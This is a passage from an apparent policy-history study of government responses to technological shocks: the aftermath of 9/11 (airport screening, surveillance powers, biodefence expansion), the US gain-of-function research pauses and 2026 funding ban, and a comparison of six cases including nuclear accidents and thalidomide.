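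In the 1970s an FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. In 1998 the FDA allowed its sale for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors now also prescribe it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood-forming tissue.

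## September 11: how an attack expanded the state's use of technology

The harm on 11 September 2001 was deliberate, which changed whom people blamed. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had looked for faults in the plant, its operators and its regulator. After the hijackings, people asked about lax airport security and missed intelligence, but few concluded that airliners were too dangerous to keep flying. Ten days later, a member of the House of Representatives opened a debate on aid for the airlines by recalling what President George W. Bush had said the night before, that "enemies of freedom committed an act of war" (Congressional Record, 2001).

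If September 11 is seen as an attack, the airlines were victims. The US government compensated them, took over much of their security work and gave itself new powers to search for future attackers. After someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians that autumn, the government also spent far more on studying the germs it wanted to keep from terrorists.

### Federal screeners at every airport

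Before the attacks, private firms screened airline passengers, and only 5% of checked bags were screened. On 19 November 2001 Bush signed a law creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The agency had a year to put federal screeners in all 429 commercial airports, and until the end of 2002 to start screening every checked bag.

The TSA had hired 56,000 screeners by the end of 2002, compared with about 16,200 private ones before the attacks. X-ray operators had previously received about 12 hours of training, and the new screeners received more than 100. The agency's first two years cost about $11.5 billion.

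It is hard to tell how this affected air travel, because many people were already avoiding aeroplanes out of fear. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, got around this by using the fact that airports introduced the measures at different times. New York's JFK airport, for example, began screening checked bags in October 2002, while Atlanta started around the end of the year. The effect of screening at JFK is then roughly

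$$(\text{JFK}_{\text{Q4}} - \text{JFK}_{\text{Q3}}) - (\text{ATL}_{\text{Q4}} - \text{ATL}_{\text{Q3}}),$$

where each term is the number of passengers who began their journey at that airport in that quarter of 2002. A recession or a national fear of flying would affect both airports and so cancel out.

Something else might have changed at JFK alone, so Blalock and colleagues also looked at connecting passengers, who took the same flights from the same airports but had already been through security elsewhere.

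| Effect of baggage screening on | All airports | 50 busiest airports |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers starting a journey | −6% | −9% |
| Passengers starting a trip of under 500 miles | −12% | −16% |
| Connecting passengers | No clear change | No clear change |

The larger fall on short trips makes sense because people can more easily drive those distances. Replacing private screeners with federal ones had no detectable effect on passenger numbers. The inconvenience of queueing with luggage seems to have mattered more than who ran the checkpoint.

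Blalock and colleagues tested whether a fall of 6% was plausible. If screening took an extra 30 minutes and travellers valued their time at $25 an hour, it added $12.50 to a trip that cost about $330 in fares and time, or 3.8%. Earlier research suggested that a 1% price rise reduces demand by at least 1.6%, which gives a fall of about 6%. (Those earlier estimates concern fares, which made up only $180 of the cost, so a delay of 15 minutes would have been enough.)

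The check on connecting passengers is weaker at the busiest airports, where the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%. Nearly every airport was screening bags by January 2003, which left no comparison group for later months, so the study can't show whether passengers came back once the queues got shorter.

It estimates that baggage screening cost airlines $1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2002, about 11% of what they lost because of the attacks in the same quarter of 2001. The estimate assumes every airport screened bags for the whole quarter, but 33 of the 50 busiest probably didn't start until the last few weeks, so the figure is more useful as an estimate of what a full quarter of screening would cost.

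### Extra deaths on the road

Driving is much more dangerous than flying the same distance, so people who drove instead of flying after the attacks put themselves at greater risk. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated that the public's response to the attacks led to 344 road deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in total, after allowing for weather, economic conditions and existing trends. Another version of the paper gives 327 a month and as many as 2,300 in total, more than three-quarters of the number killed in the attacks.

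The monthly figure is based on the last three months of 2001, because the statistical model gives 2002 and 2003 their own averages. Those three months account for about 980 deaths. The estimate of the other 1,300 or so depends on how slowly people returned to flying, which is much harder to measure. The researchers calculated that extra miles driven account for about 185 of the 327 deaths a month. The rest would have to come from more dangerous driving, such as long journeys by tired or anxious people, or from something unrelated to the attacks.

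Other evidence is mixed. Road deaths rose substantially in many states far from New York, particularly in the Midwest. But in the first 20 days after the attacks, the national fatality rate hardly changed, although less severe injuries increased. Twenty days is a short time to detect such an effect. The attacks probably did cause hundreds of extra road deaths, but 2,300 is best treated as an upper estimate.

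Blalock and colleagues separately estimated how many road deaths resulted when baggage screening led people to avoid flying. They multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip and by 15 road deaths per million lost boardings, which gives about 129 deaths in one quarter. This seems too high. American roads had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles at the time, so even if every lost trip had become a drive of 1,215 miles each way, the median distance in the flight data, there would have been about 117 deaths. Many of these people would have stayed home instead, and most of those who drove would have made shorter trips.

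Whatever the exact number of deaths, nobody can say which of the drivers would otherwise have flown. The deaths looked like ordinary car accidents, so they created little pressure to make flying more convenient. Germany's extra deaths from coal smoke drew little political attention for the same reason.

### A rescue for the airlines

Congress passed an airline rescue eleven days after the attacks. The law provided $5 billion in emergency payments, according to *Aviation Assistance* (2003) by the GAO, Congress's auditor, and up to $10 billion in federal credit, according to ProPublica's *H.R.2926*. It also set up a compensation fund for victims and limited the airlines' liability for the attacks. Congress helped the airlines because it saw them as targets, whereas a nuclear utility that caused an accident could expect fines and a huge clean-up bill.

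*Bailing Out Congress* (Lewinsohn 2005) argues that legislators wanted to stabilize the airlines briefly and reassure the country, without reshaping the industry. They tried to compensate the airlines only for losses caused by the attacks, which required estimating how much the airlines would have lost anyway. The same counterfactual problem makes it hard to measure the effects of a disaster.

Several of the largest U.S. airlines later merged: Delta with Northwest in 2008, United with Continental in 2010, and American with US Airways in 2013. The attacks were at most a partial cause. American had bought the failing airline TWA in April 2001, and United had tried to buy US Airways until the government objected that July, so airlines were already under pressure to consolidate.

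Nobody can confidently blame the September 11 attacks for the airline mergers that came seven to twelve years later. The attacks weakened the airlines, and both US Airways and United filed for bankruptcy in 2002, but cheaper competitors, expensive fuel and the 2008 financial crisis weakened them too. The government rescue may even have delayed some mergers by keeping struggling companies independent.

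### The Patriot Act and the privacy laws that never passed

Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, according to Proton, a company that sells encrypted email. Congress could act within 45 days of the attacks because officials already had a list of powers they wanted, some of which Congress had refused them in the 1990s. The act made it easier to follow a suspect from one phone to another in intelligence cases. It also let the FBI demand almost any business record with an order from a secret court.

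In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked Congress for a law limiting how websites could use personal information. Congress was discussing several privacy bills in 2001 but set them aside after the attacks. The bills might have failed anyway, because many companies opposed them and the commission's new chairman preferred to enforce existing laws. Without new limits, companies went on collecting personal data that the government could later buy or demand.

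The most ambitious plan to use such data was Total Information Awareness, which the Defense Department's research agency began in 2002. Its designers hoped to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in huge collections of records that could include people's travel, purchases and medical histories. The public reaction was hostile, and Congress cut its funding in 2003. But Congress let the intelligence agencies keep some of the tools for use against foreign targets, and they continued parts of the research.

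Data mining was spreading through the government at the same time. In 2004 Congress's auditors counted 199 federal data-mining projects, running or planned. Most aimed to improve services or catch fraud and had nothing to do with terrorism, so the attacks can't explain them.

### Powers that took years to remove

Soon after the attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. At first the agency relied on the president's authority alone. From 2006 it relied on a secret court's interpretation of the Patriot Act. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the details in 2013. The following year a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation.

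The USA Freedom Act ended this bulk collection in 2015. Phone companies then kept the records, and the government needed a court order to search them for a particular person or number. This was a real restriction, but it came almost 14 years after the attacks, and only because of a large leak.

Another power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expired in June 2026. The section, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. Agencies could also obtain messages Americans exchanged with those foreigners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. The collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers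 Before New Congress* (2026).

This lapse may not last. Officials have a strong reason to want Section 702 back, because the government says it contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, Michigan Public (2026) reports. In November 2026 senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew it before a new Congress took office. Sledge recounts that support in their party had collapsed in the spring, when President Trump chose a political loyalist to run the intelligence office. Opposition to surveillance itself had also been growing. In 2024 the House split 212–212 on whether to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages.

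The attacks explain when the state gained these powers better than they explain how large surveillance eventually became. People were moving more of their lives onto phones and computers, and storing data was getting cheaper, so the agencies would have wanted to collect more in any case. Without the attacks, they would probably have had to argue publicly for each new power separately.

### Tighter rules on dangerous germs

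In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, according to the Justice Department. Congress responded by restricting who could work with dangerous germs.

After September 11, the US government could build on an existing scheme for controlling dangerous germs and toxins. A law passed after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 had required the health department to list the most dangerous ones, called select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. But a laboratory that already held anthrax and did not transfer it did not have to register.

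Congress passed the Patriot Act at the height of the anthrax scare, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* The act made it a crime to hold any biological agent without a peaceful purpose, and barred some people, including those with certain criminal records, from handling select agents. A 2002 law extended the rules to everyone who possessed or used select agents. Laboratories had to register, write security plans and accept unannounced inspections, and the FBI checked the background of each person with access. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that the health department had fined 13 organisations a total of about $2 million by April 2009.

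### More money and more laboratories

The government also paid for far more research on the germs it was restricting. The table combines funding figures from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) with the GAO's counts of laboratories registered with the health department at biosafety level 3. This is the second-highest level, where staff handle germs such as anthrax.

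| Year | Federal biodefence funding | Registered level-3 laboratories | People cleared to handle select agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 billion | – | – |
| 2002 | $5.0 billion | – | – |
| 2003 | $5.6 billion | – | – |
| 2004 | $7.2 billion | 415 | 8,335 |
| 2005 | $9.5 billion | 782 | 9,603 |
| 2006 | $6.7 billion | 1,086 | 10,134 |
| 2007 | $6.2 billion | 1,176 | 10,473 |
| 2008 | $6.8 billion (proposed) | 1,362 | 10,365 |

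The 2005 peak in funding includes $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs that would have few other customers. Less than 2% of the funding from 2001 onwards went towards preventing states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

Most civilian biodefence funding also served other purposes. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, count $78.8 billion of this funding from 2001 to 2014, including the amount proposed for the final year. Only $13.9 billion was for programmes concerned solely with biodefence. The rest was for programmes that also supported work such as basic research on infectious diseases and preparing hospitals for emergencies. Some of this work would have been funded anyway, but the sudden jump in funding in 2002 is hard to explain without the attacks.

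The laboratory count has problems too. It starts in 2004, so it misses the first years of the expansion, and organisations could count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. Including laboratories registered with the agriculture department, the total rose from 705 to 1,643 in four years, while the number of people cleared to handle select agents rose by only 24%. The amount of work therefore probably grew less than the number of laboratories. Still, public-health laboratories, which were counted separately, doubled their level-3 facilities from 69 to 139 between 2001 and 2003.

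Some scientists thought the new rules were making research inefficient. Elizabeth Casman's group found that researchers had published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 but only 3 afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The rules don't explain the whole drop. Funding had risen several times over, so papers per dollar would have fallen unless the number of papers rose just as fast, and some of the money was for buildings and products. The field grew after 2002, with more papers and more new authors, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions the way drug research had after 1962.

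Stricter rules and more money make sense together if the government blames a technology's user. It wants to keep the technology away from people like the attacker, but it also wants to understand the threat and develop defences, which means doing more of the dangerous work itself. A shock from misuse can therefore restrict private access while enlarging the state's own programme, and this could also happen with AI. Surveillance followed only half of this pattern, since the state gained powers but companies faced few new limits.

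### A suspect inside the programme

The government had tightened the rules and increased the funding long before it settled on a culprit. In August 2008, the FBI accused Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who had died a few days earlier. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after more than 10,000 interviews, concluding that he had acted alone. A scientific committee later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). Ivins never stood trial, so no court tested the rest of the evidence.

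If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider, and the response gave many more people the same kind of access. Background checks can exclude known criminals but are much less useful against a respected scientist with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* warned that new laboratories could raise the risk of an attack by providing materials or training.

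Nobody was responsible for weighing that risk against the benefits. Each agency had built what it thought it needed, and in 2009 the GAO found that no federal body was tracking the combined danger or knew how many level-3 laboratories the country had. Accidents continued. In July 2014, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on its campus. Three months later, the government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. In 2015, the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years, according to the GAO.

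## Gain-of-function research: pauses ordered without a proven disaster

The US government has twice stopped paying for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, although nobody has shown that such an experiment ever caused an outbreak. The first pause, in 2014, halted 21 projects on three kinds of virus, and the government later exempted about half of them. The second began in 2025, stopped at least 40 projects on a much wider range of organisms, and led to a ban on federal funding in July 2026. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19, which emerged between the two pauses, explains much of why the second went further.

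### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 a Dutch laboratory and an American one each announced that they had produced H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Few people had ever caught H5N1, nearly all of them from birds, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. One estimate for COVID-19 in the United States is 1.1%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). (The bird flu figure is probably too high, because doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill.)

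The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, had funded both experiments. They harmed nobody, but critics feared that the virus might escape or that the published results would help someone make it on purpose. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then approved revised versions of the papers in March 2012.

By then flu researchers had stopped this work themselves. In January 2012 they announced a 60-day halt, which they extended to a year. The government published new rules in February 2013, a month after the halt ended, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities had also acted before the government did, but they created a permanent body to inspect one another. The flu researchers created nothing similar, so further oversight was left to the agencies that funded their work.

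### Unrelated accidents and the pause of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July it admitted contaminating a sample of milder flu with H5N1 and sending the sample to another government laboratory. The NIH found the forgotten smallpox vials that same month.

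None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. They mattered because defenders of the ferret research had relied on the argument that well-run laboratories were safe, and the CDC was supposed to run some of the best. That July a group of critical scientists, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for researchers to curtail such experiments until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits.

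The White House adopted much of this idea in October. It paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded them, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the American ferret study, told NPR in *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about his current ones.

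The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about research it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were trying to develop a laboratory animal for testing treatments, work few critics had wanted to stop.

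The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, began reviewing proposals case by case. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists, thought the principles behind the new review were reasonable but wanted a stronger process. By early 2019 reviewers had cleared both laboratories behind the ferret experiments to resume similar work, so the pause delayed the research that had started the dispute but did not end it.

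Nobody appears to have measured how the pause affected scientific output. A researcher could compare the ten exempted projects with the eleven that stayed halted, but the NIH chose which to exempt, and a comparison of only 21 projects could detect only a very large effect. The later review is also hard to assess because the department did not publish its reviewers' assessments or disclose how many proposals researchers had withdrawn, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review deterred researchers.

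### One funder and few opponents

Stopping this research took much less effort than stopping a reactor programme. The NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, as it notes in its *Request for Comment* (2026). A laboratory that defied it over one experiment would have put its other grants at risk. The NIH also had influence over the Dutch laboratory, because it was paying for some of its work. Officials had only 14 institutions to contact, so they could write to each one.

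The commercial stakes were also small. Utilities had billions of dollars in half-built reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and Merrell wanted to sell a sedative. Halting a flu project delayed a research group's work and perhaps ended some careers, but no large industry depended on the results. Scientists were also divided over the research, so politicians could restrict it without appearing to overrule the whole profession.

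The White House could act without Congress because it was deciding what to fund, not making the experiments illegal. Members of Congress have introduced bills to ban or restrict this funding since 2021, but both pauses came from the executive branch. The executive branch can impose a pause quickly and change it just as quickly. In 2025, a new administration discarded its predecessor's policy as universities were getting ready to follow it.

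### Two estimates, millions of times apart

Supporters of the research argue that viruses will keep mutating whether or not anyone studies them. If scientists know which changes would help a bird virus spread between people, they can watch for those changes in nature and decide which vaccines to prepare. Critics doubt that the research has produced useful vaccines or drugs. They prefer safer methods, such as working with weakened viruses, building computer models or developing vaccines that protect against many strains. Supporters reply that these methods can provide evidence that a wild virus could start a pandemic, but only a gain-of-function experiment can prove it.

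The two sides disagree even more about the chance of an accident. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, started from four infections among staff in about 2,000 laboratory-years at American high-containment laboratories, or 0.2% a year. They took the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic to be between 5% and 60%. The yearly risk from one laboratory is then between

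$$0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.0001 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.002 \times 0.6 \approx 0.001.$$

At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1–10% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch ferret study, replied that his laboratory had many extra safeguards. He calculated that the laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

Neither figure is reliable. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on infections in laboratories that worked with other germs, and precautions designed for flu could make an infection much less likely. Fouchier got such a small number by multiplying the chances of several safeguards failing, which works only if the failures are independent. One mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. For example, when CDC staff wrongly believed that their anthrax was dead, they stopped taking the precautions they would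 have used with live anthrax. Fouchier's extremely low estimate therefore needed much stronger evidence than the higher one, and he did not have it.

No single database collects reports of laboratory accidents in the United States, and many accidents go unreported outside the institution where they happen. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers therefore doubt that anyone can reliably weigh the risks against the benefits. Others point out that people in many fields assess risks with incomplete data.

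### The unsettled origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, where a market sold live wild animals and a leading laboratory studied bat coronaviruses. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably emerged through a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority considered both an accident and a natural origin plausible. The CIA favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, but with low confidence. That June an expert group at the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence suggested the virus had spread to people from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not provided the information the group had requested.

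This also became a dispute about American policy, because the NIH had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan through EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit based in New York. In one experiment, researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. These viruses were too distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic to be its source, but some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped the experiment. Others answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. The NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 review applied.

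Chernobyl's fallout revealed its source within days, but a virus's spread around the world reveals much less about where it began. Investigators needed early patient records, animal samples and laboratory notebooks, and the Chinese government controlled most of them.

Even so, the suspicion was enough to influence policy. Critics had been warning of such an accident since 2011, so the pandemic strengthened their case even without proof that a laboratory caused it. Someone who gave the laboratory explanation only a 10% chance could still reasonably want stricter rules after a disease had killed millions of people. But the uncertainty made it harder to agree on which rules to adopt. After thalidomide, Congress could see that nobody had supervised Merrell's trials, whereas the cause of COVID-19 is too uncertain for anyone to identify a rule that would have prevented it.

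The government's biosecurity advisers began discussing tighter rules before the pandemic, in January 2020, then put them aside to work on COVID-19, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times*. The advisers' proposals led to a May 2024 policy that required special review for more experiments. The policy was narrower than a 2023 version that had worried many scientists, according to the *Science* report in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the experiments.

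### Tuberculosis and the pause of 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also required agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready.

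The order's definition was broad, and officials applied it broadly. The NIH's leaders asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list projects that might fit the definition. The staff shortened the list to the projects they judged dangerous. But Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to the agency's statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

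| | Pause of 2014 | Pause of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Accidents in federal laboratories | Suspicions about COVID-19's origin |
| Scope | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Infectious agents and toxins in general |
| Projects halted | 21, with exceptions for 10 | 40, then at least several more |
| Outcome | Case-by-case review from December 2017 | Funding ban in July 2026, with the projects still on hold |

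About half of the 40 projects involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not work directly with pathogens.

The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, objected that the suspended awards had all passed peer review and complied with the existing safety rules. Scientific societies made a similar complaint in a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology, warning that the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests. Their warning is plausible for the tuberculosis work, but as with the first pause, nobody has measured the loss.

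The new policy was due within 120 days, in early September 2025. The White House released it on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. By then, the pause, which was meant to be temporary, had lasted more than a year with no working review process.

### A ban with a balancing test

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers experiments that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat.

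Earlier policies focused on listed organisms or those that could cause a pandemic. This policy covers any biological agent that can cause disease or other serious damage, including to crops. It also bans re-creating extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 flu, and working to create "mirror" organisms, microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and some scientists think banning this work is premature.

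If an experiment might meet the definition, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be evaluating their own work. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, but agency heads can ask for an answer within 30 days if the work is needed in a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The government, which had greatly expanded its biodefence research after 2001, therefore kept a fast route for projects it wanted.

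Scientists who break the rules, or fail to recognise and report dangerous work, can lose federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. Universities must also agree that their compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them for fraud if they certify a project wrongly.

Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, warned in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports his concern. Under one footnote, officials are supposed to weigh an experiment's possible contribution to vaccines and drugs against its possible harm, but the footnote does not explain how. One official could use it to approve many experiments, while another could read the seven outcomes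 as covering much of ordinary microbiology.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results. Allen Segal of ASM welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. He told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training in the United States (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

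The severe penalties make Gronvall's fear credible. A scientist loses some time by wrongly reporting a harmless project, but could lose a career by failing to report a dangerous one. Many will avoid any work that might count as dangerous, especially while they don't know what counts. As of mid-November 2026, the NIH had not issued its detailed guidance, and the flagged projects remained on hold, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

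The politics are also much more hostile than they were in 2014. The day after the policy's release, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had run the NIH's infectious disease institute for decades, about his handling of the pandemic. He repeatedly invoked his right not to incriminate himself, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). In October the NIH revived an emerging-disease research network but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). This restriction went well beyond gain-of-function experiments, because finding a virus in an animal does not give the virus any new ability.

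### Research that federal money does not reach

About a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Nobody knows how much of that would count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and it may be very little. The 2026 policy requires universities with federal life-science grants to report such work even when someone else pays for it. It only strongly encourages companies with no federal money to follow similar rules, and warns that ignoring them could count against a company that later applies for funding. Stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, according to the policy's first footnote.

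Research can also continue in other countries. The United States can refuse to fund experiments in China, but it then gives up the kind of influence that funding gave it over the Dutch laboratory. The Congressional Research Service warns that tighter American rules could encourage researchers to move to places with weaker ones. That would reduce risky experiments in the United States but might not make the world safer, since a pandemic can start anywhere.

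Purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, remains legal and eligible for federal funding unless it involves a country or organisation that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions begin when a scientist proposes to make such an agent.

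## What the six cases show together, and whether they are a fair sample

Most countries with reactors kept running them after Chernobyl, which may have killed thousands of people, while the US government now refuses to fund the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments even though no deaths have been proven to result from such research. Comparing the six cases rules out several simple explanations for such differences, but six are too few to establish a better one.

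| Case | Deaths | Visibility | Attribution | Industry structure | State interest | Time to main decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | None measurable | High | Plant clear, blame shared | Many utilities, exposed to each other's accidents | Moderate | 8 months (INPO) | Reshaping, some slowing |
| Chernobyl | About 30 at first, perhaps 9,000 later | High after two days | Clear | State-run at home, fossil-fuel rivals abroad | High in the Soviet Union | 5 months (two treaties) | Reshaping, slowing in some countries |
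| Fukushima | Perhaps 130 from radiation | High | Plant clear, fault disputed | Few defenders in Germany, many in Japan | Low in Germany, high in Japan and China | About 4 months (German exit) | Slowing in Germany and Japan, a pause in China |
| Thalidomide | Unknown; about 10,000 babies injured | Low for years, then high | Clear from late 1961 | Many firms, with large ones better able to bear fixed costs | Low | 11 months (US drug law) | Reshaping, slowing, consolidation |
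| September 11 | Nearly 3,000 | Very high | Clear, but to the attackers | Airlines hard to replace | High | 45 days (Patriot Act) | Acceleration |
| Gain-of-function research | None proven | Low | Disputed | One main funder, little commercial value | Low, except in biodefence | 4 months (2014 pause); 5 years from COVID-19 (2025 pause) | Slowing |

Elapsed time for thalidomide is measured from Lenz's warning in November 1961. Choosing one main decision for each case and rating its features both take some judgement. Anyone who knows how a case ended will be tempted to rate the features to fit the outcome.

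### Deaths, speed and proof

More deaths do not reliably bring a stronger response, as Three Mile Island showed. American steamboats provide a cleaner comparison because the country and the technology stay the same. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* sank while racing a rival on the Hudson River, killing at least 70 people. Congress passed a strict safety law 33 days later, though several deadlier wrecks in the previous five years had not led to one. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700, but Congress did not overhaul the inspection system until 1871. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article on early safety laws, suggests that the *Henry Clay* became national news because it sank beside New York City and many of the victims were wealthy or prominent. Most of the *Sultana*'s passengers, by contrast, were soldiers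 just released from Confederate prison camps. The boat had also been breaking existing rules, so Congress had no obvious gap in the law to fill.

A fast response isn't necessarily a deep one. The Chernobyl treaties came quickly but did not close a single reactor, while the Patriot Act came even faster and had lasting effects. For most of these quick decisions, somebody had already done much of the drafting. The IAEA had its guidelines, American security officials had their list of powers, Germany had its 2002 exit law, and Kefauver had his bill. INPO is an exception, since the utilities designed it after the accident, but they did not need a legislature to approve it.

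Governments also sometimes act without proof. The White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments in 2014 after accidents that involved no such experiment. The pause disrupted only a few dozen projects, so officials could act on a suspicion. They would probably have wanted much better evidence before closing an industry that supplied a fifth of the country's electricity.

### Which combinations went with which outcome

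Slowdowns lasted longest where the public was alarmed, few powerful groups defended the technology, and people could manage without it. This describes nuclear power in Germany and, on a much smaller scale, gain-of-function research. Japan fits the pattern only partly. Despite its strong nuclear industry and lack of domestic fuel, it at first lost more nuclear power than Germany, but it later began restarting its reactors. A strong industry and a state that depends on the technology may therefore do more to shorten a slowdown than to prevent one.

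Disasters often reshaped a technology when investigators could name a fault that someone knew how to fix and customers still wanted the product. For example, American reactor operators needed better training, and drug companies needed supervision when they tested medicines on patients. Consolidation appears clearly only in drug research, where getting each new product approved carried a large fixed cost. Acceleration followed only the attacks of 2001, when the government blamed a hostile user and wanted more of the technology for itself.

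These patterns are suggestions to test on other cases. If each of the four features is simply high or low, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations, and six cases can cover six of them at most. Some patterns will also appear by luck. Suppose coin flips decided every feature and every outcome. The chance that a particular feature would match the outcome in all six cases, or be its opposite in all six, is $2/2^6 = 1/32$. The chance that at least one of the four features would do so is

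$$1-\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^4 \approx 12\%.$$

The chance is much higher if a researcher can also try pairs of features. The nuclear accidents are not independent of each other, so there is even less evidence than the table suggests. Fukushima is the most informative case because Germany, Japan and China reacted to the same accident at the same time, so differences in the accident cannot explain why their policies diverged.

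### Accidents that changed little

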